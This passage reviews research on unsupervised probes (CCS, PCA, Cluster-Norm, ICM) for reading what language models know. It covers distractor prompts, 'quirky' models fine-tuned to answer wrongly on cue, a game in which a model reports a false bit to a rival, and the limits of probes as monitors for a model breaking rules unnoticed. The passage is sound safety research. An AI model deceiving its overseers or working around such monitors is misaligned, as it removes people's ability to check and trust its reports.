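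On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified ordinary film reviews well. After the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means separated the two words instead, as did many CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy. But when the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still mostly got it right on Chinchilla. The instruction-trained T5 was generally less affected.

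The researchers also tried a more realistic distraction, the opinion of a character named Alice. They introduced her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The text ended with "I think it is" and one of the two answers. On Chinchilla and T5, the unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The instruction-trained T5 showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

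Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only be checking whether two words match, rather than detecting Alice's beliefs. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the text ending in "positive" contains a match and the text ending in "negative" does not, so a probe that detects matches is perfectly consistent. Whether it detects Alice's beliefs or matching words, the probe has failed to track the review itself.

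The next experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states an opinion about the item being classified. The prompt contains three examples of Alice identifying a text's topic and a description of her as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers for companies but did fairly well on other topics. PCA and k-means still mostly gave the right answers for companies. The instruction-trained T5 was accurate with or without Alice's politics in the prompt, while the original T5 mainly separated companies from other topics in both cases.

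A probe that seems to follow Alice's answers in this experiment could instead be tracking whether the whole text is true. Each text ends with a statement that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", so if she always answers wrongly about companies, the text in which she gives the wrong answer is literally the true one. The experiment still shows that CCS can find quite different features depending on its random starting point, and that a user without labels would not know which one it had found.

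The researchers also tried three prompts that someone might plausibly choose, using questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. The first prompt asked whether an answer was true, the second added an instruction to take questions literally and avoid myths, and the third attributed this instruction to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the first prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. An instruction could also change what the model computes, but either way, nobody can tell which prompt works best without labels.

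Roger had found a similar sensitivity in GPT-J. CCS sometimes became less accurate on the last layer when he added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, while a supervised probe was unaffected. The extra text affected CCS less when it used activations from eight layers earlier.

Finally, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers from CCS and PCA. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This is fairly weak support for Emmons's view that the consistency loss contributes little, because any two methods that find the same feature would also agree.

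Farquhar and colleagues recommend using modified prompts like these as basic checks for future methods. In 2026, Anthropic researchers returned to the challenges facing unsupervised methods.

### How many truth-like features there are

A method with more consistency rules might avoid finding a feature as crude as "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues expect that it would still fail to distinguish the model's knowledge from other people's beliefs. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs follow much the same consistency rules as knowledge. Burns, by contrast, had expected only a few truth-like features.

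In a post about the paper, the team added that a very capable model might simulate other superhuman agents as well as humans. That would weaken Burns's idea of testing candidate features on questions people cannot answer, because a simulated superhuman agent could be confident about those too. The team thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not be directly useful for alignment, and about 70% likely that unsupervised consistency methods in general would not be either.

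The researchers had limited evidence that CCS finds the beliefs of other agents. They tried to demonstrate it with statements that imply a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Nearly all of them still thought the hypothesis 90–95% likely. A reader objected that Chinchilla only learned to predict human text, so it may have no knowledge separate from that of the people it imitates. One of the researchers agreed that the lack of more agent-like models was a significant limitation, but expected those models to simulate others' knowledge too.

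A commenter under Burns's original post had already described a case with an enormous number of truth-like features. Suppose a model stores each of d independent facts along its own axis and represents the negation of a fact by the opposite point. With d = 3, "Paris is in France" might be at (1, 0, 0), "cats are mammals" at (0, 1, 0) and "the Sun is a star" at (0, 0, 1). The negation of the first would be at (−1, 0, 0).

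Now take any direction whose three weights are each 1 or −1. It gives every fact either 1 or −1, and gives the negation the opposite value. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the two probabilities always add up to one, and multiplying the weights by a large number makes them as confident as anyone likes. Leaving normalisation aside, four of the directions classify the facts as follows:

| Direction | "Paris is in France" | "Cats are mammals" | "The Sun is a star" |
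|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | true | true | true |
| (1, 1, −1) | true | true | false |
| (1, −1, 1) | true | false | true |
| (−1, 1, 1) | false | true | true |

Reversing all the signs gives four more directions, for a total of 2³ = 8. All eight have the same consistency loss but classify the facts differently, so Burns could not dismiss them as one feature in different forms. Ten facts would give 1,024 directions, the largest number of candidates he had considered manageable, and 100 facts would give about 10³⁰.

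The commenter did not think that real networks store facts like this, but said they might store groups of facts, such as things that Democrats believe and Republicans do not. Each way of combining the groups would then give another consistent direction. Someone else replied that a network's number of parameters limits how many features it can have, so the number of features cannot grow exponentially. The commenter answered that this limit applies to features in a stricter sense, whereas CCS accepts any direction with a low loss, whether or not the network uses it.

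## Repairs and harder tests, 2024–2026

The misleading prompts in the original CCS paper strongly affected only one of six models, so they were a weak test of whether a probe can find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a better test by training models to make mistakes on cue.

### Knowledge that outlasts a false answer

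Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". For example, when an addition question contains "Bob", the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts, which stand for cases that people can check. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts had 0.87. The main result for each method is the share of this gap that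 it recovers:

share = (AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53).

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

The supervised probe in the table was the best of the seven types tested, with an AUROC of 0.79. It recovered 89% of the gap when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The right answer can therefore often be read from the activations even when the model outputs a wrong one. This was clearest in the middle layers. In later layers, supervised probes trained in Alice's contexts sometimes matched the model's output, giving Bob's answers.

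CCS and PCA rarely made that switch. They often did not work well on Alice's easy questions, but when they did, they usually worked well on Bob's hard questions too.

Burns had suggested adding the questions of interest to the training set, since CCS needs no labels. The last column of the table shows that doing this reduced the share recovered by CCS from 54% to 15%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the two methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised, and that they are useful because they tend to ignore who is speaking. A supervised method might also be able to do this.

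Prompt wording also affected the results. On the 2023 model Mistral 7B, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 67% of the gap when all prompts used the same phrasing, but none of it when they used a mixture of ten or more. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought recovery back up to 52%.

Quirky models are a fairly easy test, because nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding the truth from a probe. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a simple game in which Llama 3.1 8B had to report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. Two supervised probes were both 100% accurate with the ally. With the rival, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the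 true bit and the other 0.080, so the second was tracking the answer the model had been told to give. The prompt stated the bit outright, so the probes may only have been reading a stored copy of it, but the example shows that a probe can be perfectly accurate on honest answers without tracking the truth.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose outputs looked unusual compared with these. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

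### Normalising within groups

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to repair CCS by removing the effect of distracting words such as "Banana" and "Shed" before training. Their method averages the two activations in each contrast pair and clusters these averages. It then normalises the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster, whereas ordinary CCS does this once for the whole dataset.

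If all the "Banana" pairs are in one cluster, the distracting feature is 1 for every "positive" text in that cluster and 0 for every "negative" text. Subtracting each group's mean makes all these values 0, which removes the feature. The truth feature remains because the cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so "positive" is right for some pairs and wrong for others.

Normalising within clusters works only if the clusters do not line up with the answers. Averaging a pair cancels the difference between its true and false halves, but the average still contains information about the review. If the clustering separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, "positive" would be the right answer for every review in one cluster, and normalisation would remove the truth signal along with the distracting feature. Laurito and colleagues think the averages contain no information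 about the answers in practice, but say this needs more study.

They tested the method mainly on Mistral 7B, with film reviews and two of the distractions that Farquhar and colleagues had used:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

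The distractions were also somewhat weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Few CCS probes on Mistral 7B tracked Alice's opinion, although more did on other models. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried, because CCS was accurate with or without clusters.

Clustering did not make CCS less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, many of them based on misconceptions, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt, 73% with an instruction to take claims literally and 76% when the prompt attributed that instruction to a professor. With clustering, the figures were 65%, 74% and 76%. A supervised probe reached 81% with all three prompts, so the information was apparently equally easy to read each time, and the prompt changed how well the unsupervised methods found it. Laurito and colleagues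 note that their method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### Consistency relative to variation

Schouten and Bloem changed the definition of consistency because the original consistency loss is low wherever the activations barely vary. Their definition compares how far the two halves of a pair cancel out with how much the activations vary.

Let X⁺ and X⁻ be tables of the centred activations for the two halves, with one row per pair. Let X contain all the rows of both tables, and let C = X⁺ + X⁻. The method looks for directions v that satisfy

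(CᵀC − XᵀX) v = λv.

The solutions are called eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue λ. For a direction v of length one, λ equals twice the sum of a·b over all pairs, where a and b are the positions of a pair's two halves along v. A pair at 2 and −2 contributes −8, a pair at 2 and 2 contributes +8, and a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only −0.02. Along the direction with the most negative λ, the two halves therefore lie far apart on opposite sides of zero.

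Standard linear algebra solves this equation directly, so the method needs no training or random starting point. On Llama 2 7B, it matched CCS on datasets where CCS gave stable results. On datasets where CCS was less stable, it fell between the best and worst of 30 CCS runs. This version still favours directions with a lot of variation, as PCA does. A second version, which uses the ratio of the two quantities instead of their difference, had similar accuracy.

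The equation also gives a list of orthogonal directions, ranked by λ. This is close to Burns's proposal to find all the truth-like features and then choose among them. If one eigenvalue stands out, the contrast pairs probably isolate a single feature. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

In one of these datasets, the model has to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. CCS usually did no better than guessing. The top direction tracked whether an option was pleasant. For a host serving dinner, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction picked the right option 70% of the time, slightly more than the best CCS run. Schouten and Bloem could see the problem from the list of directions, but they still needed labels to confirm which direction corresponded to truth.

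### Truth and negation

Schouten and Bloem also used the method to study polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. They wrote four versions of each statement about where a city is, for example:

| Statement | True? | Right country named? | Affirmative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Paris is in Japan" | no | no | yes |
| "Paris is not in France" | no | yes | no |
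| "Paris is not in Japan" | yes | no | no |

They applied the equation to all four versions together. The first three directions it returned corresponded to the table's three columns, in order. This replicated an earlier finding that a small set of directions (a subspace) jointly encodes truth and polarity.

A shared subspace could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than guessing on negated sentences. The first two columns are identical for affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those can learn either feature or a mixture of the two. For negated sentences the columns are opposites, so a probe that has learned the second feature gets every answer wrong.

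Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, located the problem in the model instead. They trained supervised probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success:

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
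| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to follow instructions | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made little difference on the stronger models. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. Their results show that probes generalize better in more capable models, but their conclusion about Llama 2 7B may be too strong. Schouten and Bloem found a direction in that model that separates true from false statements about cities, including negated ones. The direction may exist even though affirmative examples alone are not enough to identify it.

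Bao and colleagues then trained probes on affirmative and negated statements, using Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on compound sentences. The probes generalized to "and" and "or" sentences on every topic, though they did better with "and" on three of the six topics. Bao and colleagues caution that such probes probably measure the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, so these results do not help distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator.

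### Consistency among a model's own labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) leaves the activations alone and looks for consistency among the labels that a model gives to a whole set of questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced it. Burns and Roger were both on the team. ICM looks for the set of labels D that maximises

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

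P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each question, the model assigns a probability to the label in D, given all the other questions and their labels, and P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled true. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it does not get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

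| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The CCS figures in this comparison are for the best layer and the better of the two possible signs, which favours CCS. However, ICM has the advantage of retraining the model, while CCS only fits a linear probe to it.

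Logical consistency again contributed less than its prominence suggests. Removing it made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. It was essential on the third task, but only because the search gave every item the same label without it. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the success to mutual predictability.

ICM also works only for concepts that are salient to the model. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

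*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, explains why methods of this kind can work. It defines a set of answers as more coherent if it can be described more briefly, given what the pretrained model already predicts. Preferring coherent answers therefore means preferring simple hypotheses, which protects against overfitting. But a popular misconception can also be coherent, and a model may assign it a higher probability than the truth.

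Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods came close to ICM on the same tasks. One was bootstrapping, in which the model labels some questions and those labels then serve as examples in the next prompt. They had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Part of ICM's success on TruthfulQA may come from a leak, because the consistency rule there effectively revealed which answers to a question had the same correct label. CCS often came close to the supervised ceiling on a few ordinary datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that these datasets are too easy to show whether a method would work where it is needed.

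### Three harder tests

Several of the same researchers then built harder datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several forms of prompting, including bootstrapping, on Llama 3.1. They also tested easy-to-hard training, which fits a probe to labelled examples of an easy task and applies it to a harder one. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. None of the methods worked reliably on any of the three challenges.

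**Features that stand out more than truth.** Canavan and colleagues showed the model a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem, and the task was to identify the right one. They added an irrelevant feature to one of the solutions at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more salient to the model. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably help CCS or PCA when the feature was the professor's agreement, although it had helped when the feature was Alice's opinion on Mistral 7B.

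The next dataset, which needed no artificial additions, contains political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers mostly matched the leaning label. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched leaning more closely than accuracy. This was true of prompting too, so the problem is not confined to probes. The 8-billion-parameter model may also have known too little about many of the facts, leaving little knowledge to find.

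Online comments gave a similar result. Asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked whether it was toxic at least as closely.

**Unbalanced training sets.** Angsten and Hays's argument about normalisation implies that CCS should fail both when "Yes" is always right and when it is always wrong. On the maths problems, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA did much worse when the training set contained only correct solutions, but as well as usual or better when it contained only wrong ones. They call the second result surprising and do not explain it.

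A more realistic task was to tell harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. Easy-to-hard training, which does not use those examples, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary, adds that unsupervised methods did poorly on this task even with balanced data, partly because of distractions such as length.

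**Questions without a right answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions. A good method should give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and put the opinions in between. With G for the scores on maths and P for those on opinions, they defined

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²].

This is close to 100% if the opinions all get the same middling score, and 50% if the two kinds of statement have identical scores. It falls if a method is confident about opinions, which raises Var(P), or if it only separates maths from politics, which moves the means apart. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. CCS largely learned to tell maths from politics, while bootstrapping labelled all the liberal opinions as correct.

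That is a problem for Burns's plan to recognise a model's own beliefs by their confidence on questions people cannot answer, because a method can evidently give confident answers to questions that have no factual answer.

### Partial gains and silent failures

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA components. They weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the rest on most examples, or by how well it did on the labelled easy task. Second, they trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, hoping the labels would rule out irrelevant features.

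Both sometimes helped, but not reliably. Only ensembles of PCA probes avoided following political leaning on the fact-checking data, and they failed on the online comments. A user without labels could not have told these two cases apart.

The researchers' main warning is that nobody can measure whether unsupervised methods are working in the cases where they are most useful, because nobody has the right answers. If someone used such a method to detect an AI breaking the law in ways people would not notice, its failure could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe. Good results on standard benchmarks would offer little reassurance, since those benchmarks lack the features that caused the trouble here.

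The tests' mix of maths and politics is artificial. The researchers did not try methods that fine-tune the model, such as ICM, or richer consistency rules than those of CCS. They also did not consider a model that deliberately interferes with the probe.

### The models behind the evidence

Most of the quirky models came from the Pythia family, built for research on language models, and had between 400 million and 12 billion parameters. The eigenvector results come only from Llama 2 7B. Wen and colleagues used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a much stronger model from 2025, but reported CCS results only for the three benchmark tasks, which they ran on Llama 3.1.

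*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applied CCS to a wider range of models, 16 in total, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers used pairs of harmful and harmless statements and checked whether a probe gave contradictory answers by accepting or rejecting both. Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker made the results worse for models that had separated the statements well, which suggests that the probes were responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. But separating harmful statements from harmless ones is a different task from separating true from false, and none of the 16 models had more than 9 billion parameters. The largest model in any of these CCS experiments was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024.
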